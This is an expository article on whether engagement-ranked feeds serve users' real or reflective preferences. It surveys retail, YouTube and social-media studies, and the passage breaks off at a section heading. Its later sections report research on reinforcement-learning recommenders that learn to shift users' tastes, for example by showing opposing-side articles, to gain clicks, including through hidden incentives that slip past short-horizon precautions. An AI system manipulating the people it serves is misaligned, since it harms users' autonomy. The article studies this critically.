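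### Putting a price on a good match

Shopping data can show what a good match is worth to people in money, which Netflix choices can't, because subscribers pay nothing extra for each film. Economists measure a buyer's gain by consumer surplus, the difference between the most she would have paid and the price. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a randomised experiment at a large online retailer, which Zielnicki and colleagues identify as the furniture seller Wayfair. Some customers saw products in a personalised order, and others all saw the same ranking of bestsellers. Those with personalised rankings searched and bought more.

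To estimate what this meant for consumer surplus, Donnelly and colleagues fitted a model of how customers search and how the retailer ranks products. They found that the retailer gave some weight to its own profit, but that personalisation still increased consumer surplus substantially. They suggest that retailers may serve customers well in order to keep them. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, add that the gains in this experiment were uneven. However, the estimate can't confirm that choices reveal what people want, because inferring customers' tastes from their choices, as this kind of model does, already assumes it.

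What customers do after buying is a better check on whether they got what they wanted. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year Wayfair experiment with nine million customers that compared personalised rankings with bestseller rankings. (Zuber works at Wayfair.) Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10 percent less likely to return a product and 2.3 percent more likely to buy again in the same category. Because customers can decide to return a product after seeing it at home, this is the best evidence in this section that predicting people's choices can also lead to choices they are happy with. Social feeds have no equivalent figure, since users cannot return what they have watched.

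Personalised recommendations may help buyers find what they want but also raise the prices they pay. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, modelled hotel bookings on Expedia. With prices fixed, personalised rankings would raise consumer surplus by 2.3 percent of booking revenue. But travellers who see hotels that suit them are willing to pay more, so hotels raise their prices, leaving consumer surplus lower than it would be without personalisation by 5 percent of booking revenue. Social feeds are free to use, so the result doesn't carry over directly, though a platform with a more appealing feed could show more advertisements.

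### Demand for extreme videos on YouTube

Defenders similarly argue that people who watch extreme political videos mostly go looking for them. Early research on YouTube tended to blame the recommender. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey, covered seven studies of extremist content, and six of them implicated the recommender in leading people to it. A 2023 sock-puppet audit, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, found that recommendations moved slightly further towards each account's own side as the account followed them. On a scale from −1 for the left to +1 for the right, the average recommendation moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing ones.

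An audit of this kind doesn't show what a person with the same history would have watched without the recommendations. If she would have watched something more extreme on her own, the recommender is making her viewing less extreme, even if its suggestions are partisan.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared what people watched on YouTube with what bots watched by following its recommendations. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, 93 of them from people who watched far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked from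 the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before the switch. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history. This supports the defenders' view that viewers can change what they get by changing what they watch, although a person trying to break a habit may lapse before watching 30 moderate videos in a row.

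Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between the real person's viewing and the bots' as the person's own preference. But the real person also saw YouTube's recommendations and presumably clicked on some, so the gap includes choices among recommended videos. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that the first 60 videos reflect.

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube, and what the site recommended to them, between July and December 2020. They tracked 290 extremist channels and 322 "alternative" ones, a broad category that includes Joe Rogan's. A small group who had earlier expressed high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing. They often subscribed to the channels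 or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3 percent of participants who did not already subscribe to such channels watched one of their videos by following a recommendation.

Chen and colleagues call this a lower bound. Their study also began after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote less borderline material, and they note that the most susceptible people may have been radicalised before then. YouTube has over 250 million American users, according to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, so 3 percent would be more than seven million people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a later set of experiments, notes that these findings leave open whether recommendations first introduced viewers to the channels.

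Both studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommender has created most of the audience for extreme channels since 2019. They give weaker support to ranking by engagement in general, because subscribing to a channel and following a link to it are deliberate acts, much closer to explicit feedback than the time a person spends on a video that autoplayed.

### From films and sofas to feeds

TikTok plays the next video automatically, and viewers decide almost at once whether to swipe past it. The case for engagement assumes that such quick decisions are considered enough to express what viewers want. Uğurel and Yabe list familiar reasons to doubt this: people give in to temptation, settle for whatever is good enough when mentally tired, and keep up habits when better options exist. Defenders can reply that the errors in individual swipes average out over thousands of them. That is true of random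 errors, as when someone leaves a dull video playing because she has put the phone down. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of a temptation that skews her choices in the same direction every night, which is why some economists model people as having inconsistent preferences.

The threat of losing users pushes a company to give them what they want only if they can leave easily. A Netflix subscriber can cancel and watch films somewhere else. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with friends who stay, so she may put up with a feed she dislikes. Leaving is easier where apps offer much the same videos from strangers, and some of the Chinese users whom Li and colleagues interviewed had left such apps.

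Finally, the argument holds only if people stay because they benefit. Netflix treats plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for whether members will remain. Its subscribers pay monthly, so those who renew have at least decided to keep paying. People can open a free app without making that decision, and may do so out of habit. Zielnicki and colleagues accept that higher retention should mean that customers are better off, but caution that the size of the benefit depends on why recommendations change what people watch. Netflix would count a subscriber as retained whether she stayed because it found her better films or because she had got used to leaving it on.

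## The case that engagement departs from what people want on reflection

People often do things they would rather not do. A party guest may eat most of a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host won't refill it, but a host who judges by the empty bowl will. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to explain why many people regret the time they spend on social media. They argue that people's impulsive preferences, which make them reach for the next chip or video, can conflict with their reflective preferences, which they would act on if they stopped to think. Engagement reflects both, but people use feeds quickly, so the data over-represents fast, emotional reactions, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) also argues.

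Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. The company can still fail at this, because it takes long sessions as evidence of happiness. Critics of social media often blame advertising, but this failure can occur without an advertising motive.

### How a feed can hold people longer and serve them worse

In the model, a user such as Ana watches videos one after another. Kleinberg and colleagues call her impulsive side system 1 and her reflective side system 2, and they judge her benefit by system 2. Four quantities describe her situation:

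- *v̄*, the value of the content, is the average benefit she gets from a video while she is still interested.
- *W* is the benefit she would get from spending the same time on something else.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each video that she still wants more on reflection. Otherwise she is done, and further videos in that session bring her no benefit.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that a video appeals to her impulses, so that she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave.

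A session has two parts. In the first, Ana still wants to be there. This part ends with probability 1 − *q* after each video, so it lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Each video in it gives her a net benefit of *v̄* − *W*.

In the second part she has had enough, but she can leave only when a video fails to appeal to her impulses. She watches at least one unwanted video with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, which equals *p*/(1 − *p*), and each one costs her *W*. Adding the two parts gives

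average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

A higher *p* lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. A higher *q* raises both, as long as *v̄* is greater than *W*. The model also assumes that Ana knows roughly what a visit is worth to her and doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose *v̄* is 3 and *W* is 1, and the company tests two changes to her feed. Feed A has videos that stay worthwhile for longer, such as a good series on sourdough. Feed B has more cliffhangers.

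| | Current feed | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span, *q* | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness, *p* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Videos she wants | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Videos she watches after that | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Session length | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Net benefit | 6 | 16 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 9 videos to 14. Feed A more than doubles the value Ana gets from a session, while Feed B removes nearly all of it. A company that measured only session length would rate the two changes equally good.

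Recording more sessions wouldn't help. Feed B has Feed A's values of *p* and *q* swapped, which leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, as well as the average. The two feeds would produce the same proportion of two-video sessions, fifty-video sessions, and sessions of any other length.

If the company makes Feed B a little more moreish, sessions grow to about 15 videos. Once *p* passes 10/11, the net benefit turns negative and Ana stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey", and say that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

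A feed can also waste Ana's time without appealing to her impulses. If she wants to fix a tap, ten padded videos will keep her longer than one short video that answers her question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed differs from the one that is best for the user, it is either more moreish or, as here, longer in span and lower in value.

### What would tell the two feeds apart

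The company could ask Ana after some of her sessions how worthwhile they were. On Feed A, longer sessions are worth more to her on average, however long they get. On Feed B, their average value peaks at about nine videos and then declines. A 30-video session is worth about 39 to her on Feed A and about −6 on Feed B. The company could never survey every session, but it could tell which kind of feed it had from a few thousand such answers.

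It could also ask how long she had meant to stay. On Feed B she wants five videos and watches 14. Minimising the difference between the two numbers would be a poor goal, though, because the difference is also zero for a feed that nobody opens.

Some behavioural data would also help, if it covered more than time spent in the app. Suppose a second user has slightly better things to do, so that *W* is 1.2 for him. He would open the current feed and Feed A but not Feed B, so with Feed B the company would see longer sessions from fewer people. This partly supports the defenders' advice to count return visits, but Ana keeps returning to Feed B even though it gives her a sixth of her previous benefit.

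Changes to the app's design offer another test. If the company adds a reminder to take a break, a user who still wants to watch will dismiss it, while one who is watching only on impulse may leave. If many users leave straight after the reminder, that suggests the feed is moreish. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these conclusions depend on assumptions about how a reminder or autoplay affects people, which the designer can't get from the data.

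Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that "more data alone is not a solution" to the problem of inferring what people want from what they do. They compare behavioural data to a sonar echo, which reveals an object's distance only if you know how fast sound travels through water. Similarly, a company can infer users' wishes from their clicks only if it has a theory of how wishes lead to clicks. Giving more weight to behaviour that usually takes more thought, such as commenting rather than clicking, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because comments can be impulsive too.

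Ana might try to correct the feed herself, but this can be difficult. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a person who wants calm music while working but listens for longer when the app plays something else. The app benefits from long listening, so to get calm music, the listener has to start listening to the other kind less often. She has to plan this ahead, because once the music is playing, her impulses determine how long she listens.

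### Snap decisions as training data

People's quick choices may also reflect biases they don't know they have. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied people's favouritism towards their own group, which psychologists have found to be stronger in snap decisions. They asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested different races and genders. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds.

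Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name attached to the recommendation suggested someone from their own group, compared with 1.4 points for participants with plenty of time. The researchers then trained one recommender system on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films recommended by the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

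A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in participants' choices, whether rushed or unhurried. The recommenders trained on those choices still favoured the participants' own group, by 3.3 places with rushed data and 1.9 with unhurried data. Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. It also ranks films by these averages, so a small difference in choices can become a large difference in position.

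The researchers also audited two of Facebook's recommenders. People said they scroll through News Feed fairly automatically but think harder about whom to add from People You May Know, which suggests new friends. The researchers recorded the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 American users and asked the users how much they wanted to see each post by a person. Among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places. They detected no gap in People You May Know in either country.

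A difference of one place in 60 is small, but in the American audit, own-race posts from the quarter that users wanted least still ranked above other posts from the next quarter up, so the ranking can't have followed users' stated wishes very closely. It is less certain that haste caused the gap, because the two recommenders also differ in other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Temptation depends on the alternatives

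Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, consider which items people choose, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues consider how long people stay. One of the three once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The paper also cites a study of the rental service Quickflix that found a similar mismatch between the films people queued and the order in which they watched them.

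In their model, each item has an enrichment *u*, which is what a person gets from it by her own standards, and a temptation *v*, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the available option with the highest score:

λ*u* + (1 − λ)*v*

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much enrichment counts when a user chooses. Suppose that λ is 0.25 for Ana, and that the app can offer her a documentary or cat videos. All the figures in this example are invented.

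| | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Cat videos | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Studying for an exam | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Online gambling | −5 | 8 | 4.75 |

Cat videos leave Ana 7 points of enrichment worse off if she would otherwise study, but 8 points better off if she would otherwise gamble. The documentary makes no difference in either case, because she ignores it. A company can't tell whether it is helping her without knowing what she would otherwise be doing, which the app's logs don't record.

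Anwar and colleagues simulated users whose alternatives outside the app were more tempting and less enriching than the items in it. Ranking by clicks served those users better than ranking by their ratings, because it kept them in the app. This result supports ranking by engagement without assuming that people choose well. The model fits Netflix and YouTube better than X or Instagram, since people choose which film to watch but see a post almost as soon as the feed recommends it.

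This also means that an extra recommendation can do harm, which would be impossible if people could simply ignore what they don't want. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar result for a page of suggested videos. If each thumbnail has a 20 percent chance of appealing to Ana's impulses, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten will. More thumbnails give her better options but make her less likely to stop and compare them.

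### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Posts in a reverse-chronological feed aren't chosen to keep people scrolling, so a long session may be a fair sign that the user is enjoying it. Once a company selects posts that lengthen sessions, it favours anything that lengthens them, including moreishness. X's reply predictor may be an example. A reply can suggest that a post was worth reading, but ranking by predicted replies also promoted ragebait.

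In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the worst case occurs when the company can change only how moreish its feed is. The feed with the longest sessions then gives users a net benefit of exactly zero. But if none of the available videos is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best feed possible. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this second case to serving salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

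### Which preferences should count?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective preferences are the person's actual ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this assumption in economics generally. They argue that it pictures a rational agent inside a psychological shell that keeps the agent from getting what it wants, and that economists have not explained how this inner agent thinks. *The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that economists can correct people's preferences without assuming an inner agent, by appealing to structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. That may not settle much in Ana's case, because she could make her attitudes consistent either by giving up crime videos or by ceasing to feel bad about them.

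*Recommended Selves* (2026) gives priority to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as Ana's wish that she didn't want to watch murders. It argues that people act authentically when they act on such desires, and that lingering on a video barely counts as a decision. But a second-order desire can come from snobbery or guilt, and it isn't obvious that guilt reflects who a person is any better than laughter does.

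Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that every recommender serves one self or the other, so ranking by engagement isn't neutral. They suggest letting users choose between the two recommenders at the start, and predict that everyone would choose the one that serves their reflective goals. That prediction is true almost by definition, because the model assumes that people who choose in advance choose reflectively. Giving Ana the choice would respect her plans, but her answer couldn't show that those plans deserve priority over what she enjoys at midnight. Real users' advance choices are also less predictable than the model's. The three Chinese users who turned personalisation off and then on again seem to have made both decisions deliberately.

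Reflective answers can also be wrong. Agan and colleagues consider whether their participants hid a real preference for friends of their own race. They reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that the same dishonesty should have produced a gap in People You May Know. The second reply is weak, because for that recommender they asked only how familiar each person was, and no answer to that question is more polite than another. *The Inversion Problem* accepts that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have practised a lot in a predictable setting. It also concedes that nobody can measure true preferences, or be sure what the phrase means.

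The objection to engagement is not an objection to entertainment. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a silly video has full value if Ana is glad on reflection that she watched it, and moreish videos may also be the ones she enjoys most. Suppose her feed starts with no moreishness (*p* = 0), a value *v̄* of 3 and a span of 0.8, and each increase of 0.1 in *p* also raises *v̄* by 0.08. Her net benefit rises from 10 to a maximum of 11 when *p* is 0.5. A company that maximised session length would raise *p* to about 0.93, where her net benefit is zero.

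The model does less well at explaining why some people seem better off without social media. In the model, Ana opens the app only if she expects to benefit, and her expectations are accurate, so on average using it can't leave her worse off than staying away. Yet Kleinberg and colleagues begin by citing experiments in which some people who gave up social media became happier. To explain those results, the model would need users who misjudge how a visit will affect them, or who open the app out of habit. It also contains no estimate of moreishness for any real feed. Experiments on self-control and an audit of Twitter help to fill that gap. Finally, the model treats Ana's tastes as fixed, so a month of crime videos can waste her evenings without changing what she wants.

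## The case that recommenders change the preferences they serve

Some AI safety researchers argue that recommenders will often change what people want, because doing so can get more engagement than serving the tastes people already have.

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". If Ana chooses among five topics each evening depending on her mood, the feed will often guess wrong, but if she always wants crime it will usually be right. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and asks what supports it. Russell's claim is stronger than the claim that feeds influence behaviour. A feed that introduces Ana to a crime channel she had never heard of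 will change what she watches without necessarily changing her preferences, since she may have wanted something like it all along.

### Why the time horizon matters

X's score for a post doesn't account for how seeing it will affect Ana's responses to later posts. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can take this effect into account. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually settles on the choices that lead to the largest total reward. In a feed, that total might be Ana's engagement over many recommendations.

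Suppose a feed will make ten recommendations to a user. If it serves her present tastes, each earns 1 point of engagement. It could instead use the first three to show videos that earn no points but change her tastes, so that the remaining seven earn 2 points each.

| | Steps 1–3 | Steps 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve present tastes | 1 each | 1 each | 10 |
| Shift tastes first | 0 each | 2 each | 14 |

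A ranker that maximises the next response compares 1 with 0 at the first step and serves Ana's present tastes. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never reaches the 2s. A ranker favours the second path only if it is trained to maximise the total across all steps.

Which path has the higher total depends on how many steps are counted, since the two are level after six. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, shifting Ana's tastes still gives the higher total, 7.6 against 6.5. When γ is 0.8, it gives the lower one, 4.0 against 4.5, and when γ is 0, only the next response counts.

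Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the second path user tampering and give a test for it. The test compares the rule a recommender has learned for what to show in each situation with the rule the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' tastes or opinions. If the two rules differ in any situation, the recommender is exploiting user tampering.

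They then simulated a setting in which a recommender could gain clicks by tampering with users' preferences. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users favour their own side more, which is a much simplified version of a backlash that some studies have found on social media.

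The trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of each session to identify which side a partisan user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which now got more clicks. It showed centrist articles to centrists, whose preferences it couldn't change.

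This shows that standard reinforcement learning can find the tampering strategy in a simulation built to contain it. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that the result is much weaker evidence about real platforms. They also tried a crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the tampering strategy even though a mostly harmless one earned about as much. But it also means a company in this simulation would lose little by avoiding tampering.

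### Why a short horizon may not be enough

Rewarding a recommender only for the user's next response is a precaution against its learning to change users, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this can fail. In the paper's terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the software's score. It is *revealed* if training would lead the software to that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the software behaves that way. Rewarding only the next response leaves the incentive to change users present, but is supposed to stop it from being revealed.

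In one test, researchers had software play a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, so software trained only on the current round should learn not to cooperate. With a plain training method, it almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, because a copy that had cooperated in the previous round scored better in the current one, so selection tended to keep copies that cooperated.

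The same thing happened on a simulated news site, where seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also shifted users' interests faster and further. It also changed the audience, because users who disliked the top articles came back less often, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user remained. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by driving away the people it predicts badly.

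Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a ranker for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. If a version does well partly because it changes users' tastes, the test will favour it, even if every version was trained only to predict the next click. This is an inference from the simulations, not a finding from any company's tests. Krueger and colleagues propose moving each copy of the software between groups of users so that it doesn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple games but not on the simulated news site.

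Tastes can also change when the recommender has no incentive to change them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind simulated a user whose interest in each item grows when she clicks on it and shrinks when she sees it without clicking. Suppose Ana's interest in crime is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means an even chance of a click. Her chance of clicking is then 62 percent, so her interest is more likely to rise than to fall, and each rise makes the next click likelier. If her interest is below 0, it is more likely to fall, and each fall makes the next click less likely. The paper proves that under fairly mild conditions of this kind, interest in an item that the feed keeps showing will move arbitrarily far from where it began.

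The simulation had 100 items, and the recommender showed five at a time for 5,000 rounds. One recommender had access to the user's exact current interests and always showed the five items that ranked highest. It optimised only for the next click, yet the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same few items. Two standard methods that mix exploration with exploitation had the same effect more slowly. Even random recommendations changed the user's interests a little. A recommender that chose items by how strongly they reinforced the user's interest changed those interests fastest, and it also maximised clicks in the long run.

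By Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, only that last recommender was steering the user, because only its choices depended on how items would change her. The others caused drift, meaning that her preferences changed as a by-product of seeing the items. Engineers need not intend steering, since reinforcement learning can produce it when the only goal they set is more engagement. Shortening the horizon may remove an incentive to steer, but drift continues under any horizon.

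Jiang and colleagues found that constant exploration and a growing supply of items slowed the drift and sometimes stopped it. Real feeds receive new videos all the time, but new topics are much rarer, so the new videos may not help if the drift is in Ana's interest in a whole topic.

The drift also depends on how people respond to repetition. In a simpler version of the model, each exposure multiplies interest by 1 + *k*. If interest starts at 1, ten exposures raise it to 2.6 when *k* is 0.1, but lower it to 0.35 when *k* is −0.1, as with a song Ana gets tired of. The paper doesn't estimate *k* for real people. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites psychological theories in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. It models users who ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences, much as some of the Chinese users swiped past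 posts to steer their feeds.

### Forecasting a shift before launch

A company would ideally find out how a new recommender will change people before using it on them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method for this. (Russell is one of the four authors.)

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what she chose.
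2. Assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. In theirs, a user is more likely to choose an item the more she values it, but her choices are partly random.
3. Train a neural network to read a history and estimate the user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe the preferences themselves, so the training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the choice rule, predict what she chose.
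4. Have the new recommender produce a list for her. Simulate her choice from the estimated preferences, add it to her history, and repeat for as many steps as needed.
5. Compare the preferences she ends up with against a baseline that the designers consider safe.
6. If the gap is too large, retrain the recommender with a penalty for moving users away from the baseline.

They compare the user's preferences with two baselines, the preferences she started with and those she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random. They measure the gap by asking how much the items she chose would have engaged her if she had the baseline preferences instead.

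Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows average scores over a session.

| How much the chosen items engage the user, judged by | Next-response ranker | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

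The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards a single type of taste. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The next-response ranker pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, though engagement was about 30 percent lower with the penalty than without it.

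A company would have to rely on estimated preferences. When the researchers used estimates, the penalised recommender still performed better, but the unpenalised one was overrated, with its three scores adding up to 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The researchers also chose a simulation in which long-horizon training would lead the recommender to change users' preferences, because users with certain tastes were more predictable and so easier to engage. They write that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice.

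Choosing the baseline is harder than improving the estimates. If the baseline is Ana's starting preferences, every change is suspect, including a new love of opera. Random recommendations avoid that problem, but they aren't the same as life without a recommender, in which she would hear about things from friends and newspapers. In the simulation, they also moved users' tastes in the opposite direction from the two unpenalised recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem for recommenders rewarded according to a fixed model of the user. If Ana becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, such a recommender will keep showing her very little of it.

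*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. For educational software, it suggests comparing the system's influence with a human tutor's. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to work out how Ana would have developed without the feed. But someone has to set the limit, and one based only on the size of the shift would restrict a good teacher as much as a manipulative one.

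### Tests with people

Recommendations can change what people say they like, at least briefly. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants listened to songs and rated them from 1 to 9. Cues from a recommendation system shifted their ratings, and cues predicting they would dislike a song had more influence when they trusted the system. But a rating given just after hearing a song is weak evidence of a lasting change in taste.

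A field experiment in China followed people for longer. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos for a large video platform, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. Each user's boost ended once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

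The reminders kept people up. During the campaign, the group with the bonus had 14.75 percent more late-night use and 2.18 percent more total use. Over the eight weeks after the bonus ended, late-night use remained between 3.6 and 6.9 percent higher. The increase in total use fell to about 1 percent and disappeared after six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and couldn't correct this until the campaign made it show them those videos. The recommendations in the eight weeks after the campaign fit this explanation. The share about games was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group, and the share about books was 2.4 percent lower. Topics that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same.

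If that is right, the recommender discovered an unstated preference rather than creating one, but the experiment can't settle the matter. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of video within each category, but a habit of opening the app at two in the morning might also have led people to watch more. The researchers reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns and wouldn't rearrange the feed, but users could have formed a habit while the recommender was rearranging their feeds. The study didn't measure sleep or well-being. It does show that a recommender's response to new data can change behaviour for weeks in a way that the campaign's designers were trying to prevent.

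Clicks can also become more extreme while everyone's tastes stay the same. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) begins with an experiment on 432 Americans in May and June 2025. For each of four controversial topics, participants chose one of ten articles about the same event and said whether they would like or share it. People with strongly left-wing or right-wing views said they would about half the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

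In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, earlier participants' choices determined the order of the articles. One version gave everyone the same list and awarded an article one point per click. The other had separate lists for the left, centre and right, and added 100 points for a like or share. In the second version, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 percent more than in the first, and on centrist articles 15 to 20 percent less.

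Each participant chose only one article per topic, so the feed had little chance to change anyone's views. Instead, the people with the strongest views pushed articles up the list, and more moderate people on the same side then clicked on them. A company that saw this pattern in its logs might conclude that its users were becoming more extreme. The experiment tested separate lists and the reward for likes only together, but simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the separate lists did more to divide left from right than the reward did.

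### Do deployed feeds steer their users?

There is little public evidence that recommenders change the preferences they serve. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly rank by predicted short-term engagement, as X does. But the paper describes a system, derived from reinforcement learning, that forecasts how strong a user's listening habit with a particular item will become. Its designers hypothesise that recommendations satisfy people in the long term by helping such habits to form.

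Pinterest has moved in a similar direction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method that credits a recommendation for what the user does later in the session, such as saving other items, and penalises behaviour that predicts poor long-term results. The method also rewards some kinds of exploration, because people tend to stay with Pinterest when they find new uses for it.

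Both systems take account of what happens after the next click, as defenders of engagement-based ranking recommend. But a system that looks further ahead can also gain from changing people's tastes, as in the ten-step example. Neither system's description shows whether it does this.

Outsiders can't apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test to a live feed, because they would have to retrain the recommender on users whose tastes never change. A company could come closer with a trial that withholds crime videos from some users. It would then need to give everyone the same feed, because past recommendations can affect what people watch without changing their tastes. X's ranked feed, for instance, has lasting effects on which accounts users follow, and those accounts keep supplying posts even if the users' tastes haven't changed.

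## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

If behaviour is a good guide to what people want, people should say they want the posts that an engagement-based ranker selects for them. Asking people about their feeds isn't enough to test this, because a feed depends on which accounts the user follows as well as which posts the ranker selects. For example, someone may see a lot of angry politics because they follow angry politicians, not because of the ranker.

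### Ten posts from each feed

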